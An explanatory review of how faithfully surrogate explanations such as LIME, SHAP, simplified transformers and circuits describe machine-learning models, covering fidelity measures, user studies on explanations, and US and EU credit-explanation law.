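Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone whose yearly repayments would exceed 30% of their income. Last year every applicant would have repaid £9,000 a year, so the model refused exactly those who earned less than £30,000. A surrogate whose only rule was "refuse anyone who earns less than £30,000" matched its decision on every application. This year, higher interest rates raise repayments to £12,000, so the model refuses anyone who earns less than £40,000. If a quarter of this year's applicants earn between £30,000 and £40,000, the surrogate's fidelity drops from 100% to 75%, although neither model has changed.

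The analyst fitted the surrogate to one set of inputs, may have scored it on a second, and now wants to use it on a third. Running both models on invented applications with higher repayments would have exposed the problem. Holding back some of last year's applications for scoring would not have helped, because those applicants would also have repaid £9,000. An analyst can measure fidelity on any inputs as long as the target model is available to run, but has to think of inputs that could reveal a mismatch.

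### The same fit in different neighbourhoods

For a local surrogate, the analyst also has to decide which inputs count as near. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear formula to the target model around one input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the formula is fitted to match.

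| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches features off, with more weight on small changes | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Changes in output |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla gradients | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
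| Integrated gradients | Shrinks all features towards zero by a random factor | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Shrinks all features by a vanishingly small factor | Slopes |

These choices matter even for simple target models. If the output is 2x and the input x is 3, the methods that add noise return the slope, 2, while the others return the slope times the input, 6. If the output is sin(πx), switching the feature off changes x from 3 to 0. The output is zero at both points, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion would all give the feature an effect of zero, although the slope at 3 is about −3.1.

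Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the permitted kind can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a surrogate fits the model near one input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

The proof uses the input where this surrogate's error is largest. That error is at least d, because no permitted surrogate has a worst-case error below d. The second neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from the explained input to this worst one.

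If f(x) = x² between 0 and 4 and the surrogates are straight lines, the best line is 4x − 2, which is never off by more than 2, so d = 2. The line that touches the curve at x = 3 fits almost perfectly nearby, but its largest error between 0 and 3 is 9, at x = 0, which is well above d.

The theorem concerns only the largest error, so the average error in the second neighbourhood could still be small, and the input that produces the largest error may never occur. The theorem also sets no limit on the error when the target model is itself of the permitted kind, because d is then zero. But it shows that people cannot ask for the best explanation of a prediction without naming a neighbourhood.

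In an experiment by Han and colleagues, which explanation methods did best depended on how the test altered the inputs. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from facts about a country, and had each method pick the features that mattered least for 100 predictions. They then altered those features and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, the methods that switch features off or shrink them did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. Similarly, G-DeepSHAP's lead over LIME and Kernel SHAP in a test that hid pixels might disappear in a test that added noise to them.

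### Missing the nearest decision boundary

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have led to an approval. That depends on the nearest part of the target model's decision boundary, where its output switches from one class to the other. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that LIME can miss this part of the boundary. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three surrogate boundaries had similar slopes. Near one point, LIME's line sloped upwards while the forest's nearest boundary sloped downwards.

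LIME had picked up the overall shape of the forest's boundary because it draws perturbations from the whole range of the data. Giving distant perturbations less weight was not enough to correct this. Laugel and colleagues then measured fidelity inside circles around the three points and found it was lower in small circles than in large ones, although a local explanation should be more faithful close to the point it explains.

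Their own method first looks for the boundary by generating points at increasing distances from the input until the target model gives one of them the opposite output. It then samples evenly around that point and fits a linear surrogate there. The scores below are for small neighbourhoods around the explained inputs. A score of 1 means the surrogate ranks every positive case above every negative one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

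| Data set | LIME | LIME, narrower neighbourhood | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood solved most of the problem for the crescents but helped little elsewhere, so the location of the samples mattered more than how widely they spread. However, the new surrogate describes the boundary rather than the applicant's own surroundings. This makes it more useful to someone who wants a different decision than to someone who wants to know how a small rise in income would affect their risk score. The nearest boundary point may also describe an applicant who could not exist. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the later variants of LIME that change the sampling.

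### What the average score hides

The squared disagreement between Burger's local surrogates, from the opening section, and their neural network was about twice as high near the explained inputs as it was overall. Breaking the test points down by distance explains this difference.

| Distance from explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
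| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall figure is the average of the three regions' figures, weighted by their share of the points. The nearest region contributes only 0.043 × 0.1094, or about 0.005, so even a perfect fit there would hardly have changed the overall figure. At the explained inputs, where the network's probability was about 50%, the surrogates were off by an average of 19 percentage points. Fitting them to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs made almost no difference. The neighbourhoods were probably too wide, because Burger used random noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the crescents in this data set are about three units across.

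The Brier score is the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If the target model's probability f were correct, forecasting with the surrogate's probability g instead would worsen the expected Brier score by exactly the squared disagreement between the two, (g − f)². For example, if f = 0.5 and g = 0.7, the expected score would be worse by 0.04.

An error of 0.04 may be good or bad, depending on how hard the target model is to imitate. Burger therefore proposed Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor on the same inputs:

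skill = 1 − D(surrogate, target) ÷ D(reference, target)

D is the mean squared difference between two models' outputs. If the reference always predicts the average of the target's outputs, the skill equals R-squared, which was about 0.95 for the four borrowers in the opening section. The target model's figures for those borrowers are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Suppose the bank already has a rule of thumb that predicts 15 for the first two and 35 for the other two. The rule's D is 25 and the surrogate's is 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5, so the surrogate's skill compared with this rule is only 1 − 6.5/25 = 0.74.

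Burger measured skill against a constant, the network's average output over the perturbations in the fitting set. Near the inputs they were supposed to explain, the surrogates had a skill of 0.258, which means their error was only about a quarter lower than the constant's.

### Perturbations that could not exist

Perturbations can also describe people who could not exist. In a second experiment, Burger took five numerical features from a census data set (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours) and generated 5,000 perturbations for each of 250 people. Adding independent random noise to each feature broke a physical constraint in 72.87% of the perturbations. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.20%.

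Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses, which the data set records as amounts of zero or more. Many people have zero for both. For them, random noise makes each amount negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 1 − ½ × ½ = 75% of perturbations. Preserving correlations does not help, because the noise still pushes amounts below zero.

The problem depends on the sampling method and the features. Perturbations drawn from the 150 most similar real people broke no constraints. LIME's sampler broke them only 0.21% of the time on a different set of six features, which left out capital gains and losses. The 73% therefore shows a risk with any feature that often sits at a hard limit, not a typical rate for LIME.

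Other perturbations are possible but very unlikely. In breast-cancer data, a tumour's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When noise was added to each feature independently, 66.4% of perturbations had an unusual combination of the two, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, both rates were about 7%.

The target model's training data included nobody with a negative capital gain, so training did not determine what the model should output for such a person. The surrogate has to fit both those outputs and the ones for real people. Burger notes that this does not prove the surrogate wrong, and that an engineer may have good reason to test a model on strange inputs. However, a model's owner can exploit differences between the perturbations and real inputs to obtain explanations that look harmless.

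### Steady fidelity, changing reasons

The random-forest experiment mentioned earlier kept the target model and the people fixed and varied only the perturbations. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's linear formula to six sets of perturbations and scored each fit on the 50 people in a separate test set who were most similar to that person. The last column shows how often the feature with the largest coefficient differed from the one in the first row.

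| Source of the perturbations | Squared disagreement | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real people | 0.00642 | |
| The same, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

In the second row, only the random draw changed, yet about one person in 12 would have received a different main reason for their prediction. Shuffling, which breaks the links between features, raised this to about one in five, while the disagreement stayed almost the same. At the explained person's own input, the shuffled versions matched the forest slightly better. Nobody knows which coefficients are right, and we cannot work it out from the fidelity scores.

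LIME's own sampler gave a different top feature for nine in ten people and had 2.7 times as much disagreement. It differs from the other samplers in several ways, including how far its perturbations spread, so Burger does not attribute the result to any single difference.

Researchers also use "stability" to mean different things. Shrestha and colleagues call HF-LIME stable because its errors varied less than LIME's across data sets and neighbourhood widths. But coefficients can change, as they did in Burger's experiment, even when errors are steady. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares the coefficients, over repeated runs and between neighbouring inputs. Its measures are closer to what an applicant would care about, namely whether they would get the same reasons tomorrow and whether someone with a nearly identical application would get similar ones.

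### Simplified transformers

Surrogates inside networks have the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the type of the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To do this correctly, a transformer must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed.

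The network's second attention layer does this search by comparing a list of 32 numbers for each position. Friedman and colleagues simplified the layer in three ways:

- keeping only the few directions in which the lists vary most
- sorting the lists into clusters and replacing each list with the centre of its cluster
- putting all of the attention on the highest-scoring position, where the original spreads it over several

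They worked out the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. The third simplification needs no data.

With only four directions left, the simplified network still matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing that had occurred in training. On new structures, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The familiar test strings were short, so Friedman and colleagues also tested new structures of similar length, and the gap remained. Simplifying the network by clustering had the same effect. Anyone who studied these simplified networks would have underestimated how accurate the original was on new structures.

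The third simplification erred in the other direction. It matched the original network on new structures but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right. It would therefore have made the original look a little more reliable than it was.

The errors suggest that the simplified versions still recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost some precision about the exact depth. This was enough for familiar strings, but on new strings their attention often landed an even number of positions too early.

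The researchers also trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java programs, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified versions matched the originals' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues about which bracket comes next. The gaps were largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the program. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy earlier words, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

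Including unfamiliar strings when choosing the directions and clusters might close some of these gaps. But a feature that matters only in rare cases may cause little variation in the network's numbers, and a method that keeps the largest variations would still discard it. Friedman and colleagues studied only small networks and simplified one component at a time. They suspected that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

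### Circuits in GPT-2 Small

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a whole circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. If John and Mary go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2023, it lists the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left.

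That procedure should fail if the prompt also repeats Mary's name, for example with "Mary was happy" in the middle. Nainani and colleagues compared the circuit with the full model on 200 prompts of each kind. The scores are the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one, so higher is better.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
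| Both names repeated | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary named three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the original prompts, the circuit's performance was within about 10% of the model's. On the new ones, the model's performance dropped, but the circuit's barely did. The circuit succeeded because of how researchers test circuits. They replace every path outside the circuit with its average value, which leaves only one path into the parts that detect repetition, and it starts at the second "John". Those parts therefore always marked John as the name to suppress, which was always correct.

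When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found the same components as Wang and colleagues every time, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. The original circuit therefore contained parts that GPT-2 reuses, but on its own it was a poor surrogate for the model outside the prompts used to find it.

### Longer explanations for unfamiliar text

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal state as a few active features, also do worse on unfamiliar text. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network and its autoencoders on the same simple stories, which had no spelling mistakes. When they put one typo in every word, the autoencoder for the sixth layer needed nearly 30% more features to describe a story than it did without typos.

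The same happened in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Typos in 5% of the words in exam questions lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose as the researchers added more typos. Suresh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text makes the network use spurious concepts. But for the small network, typos were as new to the autoencoder as to the network, so some of the extra features may appear because the autoencoder handles typos poorly.

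In either case, the change can warn a reader that an explanation has left familiar ground. Suresh and colleagues combine two signs in one score:

reconstruction error ÷ typical error + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ)

zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds about 4.6 times its activation. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the network's state badly or relies on rare features. A user can compute it without knowing the correct answers but needs access to the network's internals.

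The training text also affects which features an autoencoder learns. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that both found. For Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, the share was 29% with text that the model itself generated, but 13% with a collection of instructions unlike the model's training data. However, self-generated text was no better than a broad collection of web text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 9% with self-generated text and 11% with web text, so most features did not recur with either.

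A feature that works on unfamiliar text may still be hard to identify in advance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked in Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked across several kinds of data, but the standard search method did not find them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature can avoid false alarms on unfamiliar images but miss many familiar examples of its own concept, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough to show that the feature works.

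### Forecasting behaviour on new inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's internals on familiar inputs could be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could label them all correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

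All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on new ones some checked the nesting, others counted symbols, and a few used only the first symbol. Those few could not have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabeled half of the unbalanced ones, so no surrogate fitted to their outputs on familiar strings could have revealed it.

The networks' internals were more informative. Some attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that each determine which positions in the input to draw on) marked the positions where the nesting went wrong. Networks that showed such heads on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones.

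Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks with one type of nesting head, accuracy on new strings fell, as expected. In networks with the more common type, accuracy rose, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they predicted its presence.

The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across the networks, its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. Intervention experiments are the strongest evidence for many claims about surrogates inside networks, but their results on familiar inputs may not hold on others.

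Their forecasts relied on comparing many networks trained on the same task, which a bank or hospital with a single model can rarely do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, got more encouraging results with individual language models. They predicted whether a model's answers would be correct in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the internal variables that drive the right answer are present, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods that ignored which internal features affect the answer. However, they predict only whether an answer is right, while a surrogate has to predict the answer itself.

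## Do surrogate explanations help the people who rely on them?

An engineer may use a surrogate to find faults in a model, a doctor may use one to decide whether to trust a prediction, and a bank may use one to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. If a surrogate helps with one of these tasks, that is only weak evidence that it will help with the others. An engineer misled by an explanation can test it and lose only a few hours, but a loan applicant usually gets a single letter and can't check the explanation against the model.

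### Finding faults in a model

The original LIME paper provides the most favourable evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong (a husky in snow and a wolf without snow). The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

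| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The trial had no control group, so some students may have changed their answers because they looked at the photographs twice. Twelve had already suspected the snow from the two mistakes alone, but a second look probably can't account for the full rise to 25.

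Two larger trials used the classifier of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, which correctly classified 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who compared only the scores on posts would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online, 100 for each method of producing explanations, and showed them the explanations of six posts. Most of them picked the better classifier.

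In the other trial, people without training in machine learning read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words for it to ignore. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. This is stronger evidence than the students' opinions about huskies, because the researchers measured the improvement on data the participants had not seen.

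All three trials involved faults that most people recognise once someone points them out, such as treating snow as evidence of a wolf or the word "Posting" as evidence about religion. If a medical model gave too much weight to a genuine symptom, the fault could go unnoticed because a list of important features would look reasonable.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability in 32 undergraduates, who gave over 2,100 answers. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people in census records as having high or low incomes.

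Each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. The student then saw explanations of the same 16 examples and made the predictions again. Half of the test used new inputs, and the other half used altered versions of inputs whose outputs the student already knew. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so students could not score well just by giving the true answer. Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output for 70.7% of the census cases and 62.7% of the reviews.

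| Explanation | Change on census records (points) | Change on film reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Similar known examples | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Steps that would change the output | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on the census records was statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Among ten comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. If the gain is real, LIME may have helped more with census records than with reviews because people can apply a weight for education to the next person in the census, while a weight for the word "dazzling" is useless for a review that doesn't contain it.

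In general, students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them on altered inputs. They rated the combination of all four explanations among the best, yet it barely improved their predictions.

When Hase and Bansal tested new and altered inputs separately, the only significant gain was on altered inputs, where similar known examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points. A later trial, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), grouped results by how people reasoned and found gains on new inputs instead. People who worked through a chain of thresholds predicted the model's output correctly 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 63.2% without one, compared with 72.1% and 65.5% on a second data set. When people had to say how a change to the input would affect the output, explanations made little difference. Those who relied on whatever came to mind first were right 32.7% of the time with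 an explanation and 30.7% without, and on other data they did slightly worse with one.

Participants' answers on altered inputs also matched the explanation's prediction more often (43.0%) than the model's (32.7%). Any surrogate carries this risk, because a person can learn the surrogate well and still be wrong about the model. The risk matters most to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

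### Deciding when to trust a prediction

A surrogate can fail because it misdescribes the target model or because people use it badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the second problem by showing people the target model's own formula, which is at least as faithful as any surrogate. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the formula and others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions almost always made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

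In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in the model (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference did not appear when the experiment was repeated with 750 people.

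The formula also made it harder for people to catch a serious mistake. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than people who did not. The repeat had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A warning about unusual inputs may therefore help more than an explanation. The participants were not property experts, who might have noticed the bathrooms without help.

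Other studies found that explanations increased people's trust without improving their judgement to match. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that explanation interfaces raised people's trust and their sense that they understood the system, which partly explains why they relied on it too much. People with more trust agreed with the system more often and were less likely to keep their own correct answer when the system was wrong. The danger lies mostly in people feeling that they understand the system, since those who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions.

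Explanations have had mixed results with doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. In one study, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses. These counts do not show how much the explanations themselves contributed. For example, accuracy in one neurosurgical study rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the doctors received the system's predictions along with the explanations, and the predictions alone might explain most of the gain.

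The useful comparison is therefore between people who get predictions with explanations and people who get predictions alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants in that comparison. Explanations improved performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, gave similar examples or described a change that would alter the output.

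### When explanations add something

The average effect is small, but effects differ greatly between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments to see what explanations could add to what people already knew. When people tried to detect deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they judged whether a review was positive or negative, explanations contained little that they could not see for themselves and helped very little. An analyst can check for this in advance by testing people without explanations.

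People also need to find out when the model is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI systems. They measured the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between each human–AI combination and either the people or the system alone, whichever did better.

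| Studies with explanations | Results | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answers as they went | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| People did not | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The negative figure means that people with explanations did worse than the person or the system working alone, whichever was better. Often that was the system. The figure does not mean that explanations made people less accurate than they would have been with predictions alone. The evidence on feedback is only correlational, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment. But it suggests a problem for lending, where a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid and never learns whether a refused applicant would have.

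Another option is to collect human and AI judgements independently and then combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this with AI advice and explanations in 16 experimental conditions, with 1,423 people in total. The combined judgements were more accurate in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people on their own were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute. A hospital that cares only about accuracy may therefore gain more from an independent second opinion than from a surrogate.

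### American law on approximate reasons

None of these trials tested whether an explanation helps someone whom a model has turned down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied this duty to complex algorithms in *Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under the circular, the reasons must be accurate and include the principal ones, and a lender cannot use the excuse that its model is too complicated to understand.

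A note in the circular addresses surrogates. It says that post-hoc explanations, which describe a model after training, approximate the model, and that lenders who use them must still be able to validate their accuracy.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons remains because it comes from the statute (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Colorado will also require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

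A high fidelity score would be weak validation, because the main reason for a prediction can change while the fidelity stays the same, as it did in Burger's random-forest experiment. A lender has the model, so it can check more directly. If a refusal letter lists a missed payment as the reason, the lender can remove the missed payment from the application and run the model again. But if an applicant has two problems that are each enough for a refusal, removing one won't change the decision, so the lender also has to test the reasons together.

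### European law on approximate reasons

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). She argued that she had not received the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled her to.

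The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person assessed to "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes from the judgment, but it need not hand over the algorithm. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

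The word "actually" is a problem for surrogates because a small tree fitted to the firm's credit scores contains rules that reproduce most of the scores but that the firm never applied to anyone. However, the surrogate could suggest a statement for the firm to check on the real system, such as "you would have passed with one missed payment instead of three". If the check confirms it, the statement is true of the scoring system even though it came from a surrogate, but it covers only part of the procedure.

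Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. Lawyers disagree about when it takes practical effect. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that the postponement does not cover Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that in practice the right follows the high-risk timetable and so takes effect in December 2027. The first view fits the Act's dates better, because the amendment kept the 2 August 2026 start date for provisions it did not postpone, as the briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

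If the right already applies, it is hard to use for two reasons. The duties to keep technical records start only in December 2027, so for 16 months people can ask for explanations when nobody is required to keep the records that would support them. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that uses the system rather than the company that built it. A bank that bought its model may have no access to the internals, and can then only fit surrogates to the model's outputs.

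### The case against surrogates in disputes

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that surrogates cannot serve the purpose of such laws. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, in which whoever provides the explanation would prefer the decision to go unchallenged. In an adversarial case such as a refused loan, the bank chooses the explanation. Methods often disagree, so the bank can pick a convenient one without saying anything an outsider could call false.

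The bank has several choices to exploit:

- the explanation method and its settings
- the exact model, since many are about equally accurate
- the baseline for a method such as SHAP

In one of their examples, changing the baseline from one group to the whole population moved nearly all the credit from one feature to another. In another, on German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each describing a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. A bank could disclose the one about savings and omit the one about nationality. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

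An outside examiner would have to run the bank's model to check whether the explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women.

This argument is convincing for explanations that the bank selects, but it does not rule out surrogates that the examiner fits. An examiner who has run the model on 100,000 invented applications still needs to summarise the results, and could do so with a tree or formula. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs them. They also consider post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery, which fits the results of the LIME trials.

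Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the bank is hostile. Their bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay, and they ask what evidence should persuade it to reverse a refusal. If LIME shows that a higher income lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, this looks like a mistake, and the applicant might expect to win an appeal.

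Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a surrogate gives income a negative coefficient when income really should help, and the surrogate fits well enough, the model must be wrong about someone similar to the applicant, though it may still be right about the applicant. "Well enough" means that the surrogate's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the income term. If the coefficient is −0.02 for each £1,000 and the incomes in the perturbations have a standard deviation of £5,000, that variance is (0.02 × 5)² = 0.01, so the surrogate must typically be within ten percentage points of the model. They prove similar results for anchors and counterfactuals. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so an error about someone similar is a poor reason to overturn a particular decision.

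They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times with different arbitrary choices, and 60 of the models refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. This is a strong reason for a human to look at the case, although it doesn't prove that the bank's own model is wrong. The second is an error in the applicant's data, together with access to the model to check whether correcting the error changes the result. The third is relevant information that the model never had, such as a signed contract for a better job.

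Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this evidence, and that explanations alone should not count as compliance. They concede that training extra models and opening the model to queries would cost lenders money and could expose trade secrets.

### Whether an approximate explanation is better than none

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three purposes of an explanation: justifying the use of a model, helping people get a better result next time, and helping them contest a decision already made. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error somewhere nearby can be a starting point for a challenge, so LIME's strange result about income could be a reason to ask for a review even though it does not settle the case. An explanation may also reveal a mistake in the data. An applicant who has never been bankrupt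 but reads that a bankruptcy led to the refusal knows at once what to challenge. A list of the data the bank used would reveal the same mistake without a surrogate, but the applicant would have to find it among dozens of entries.

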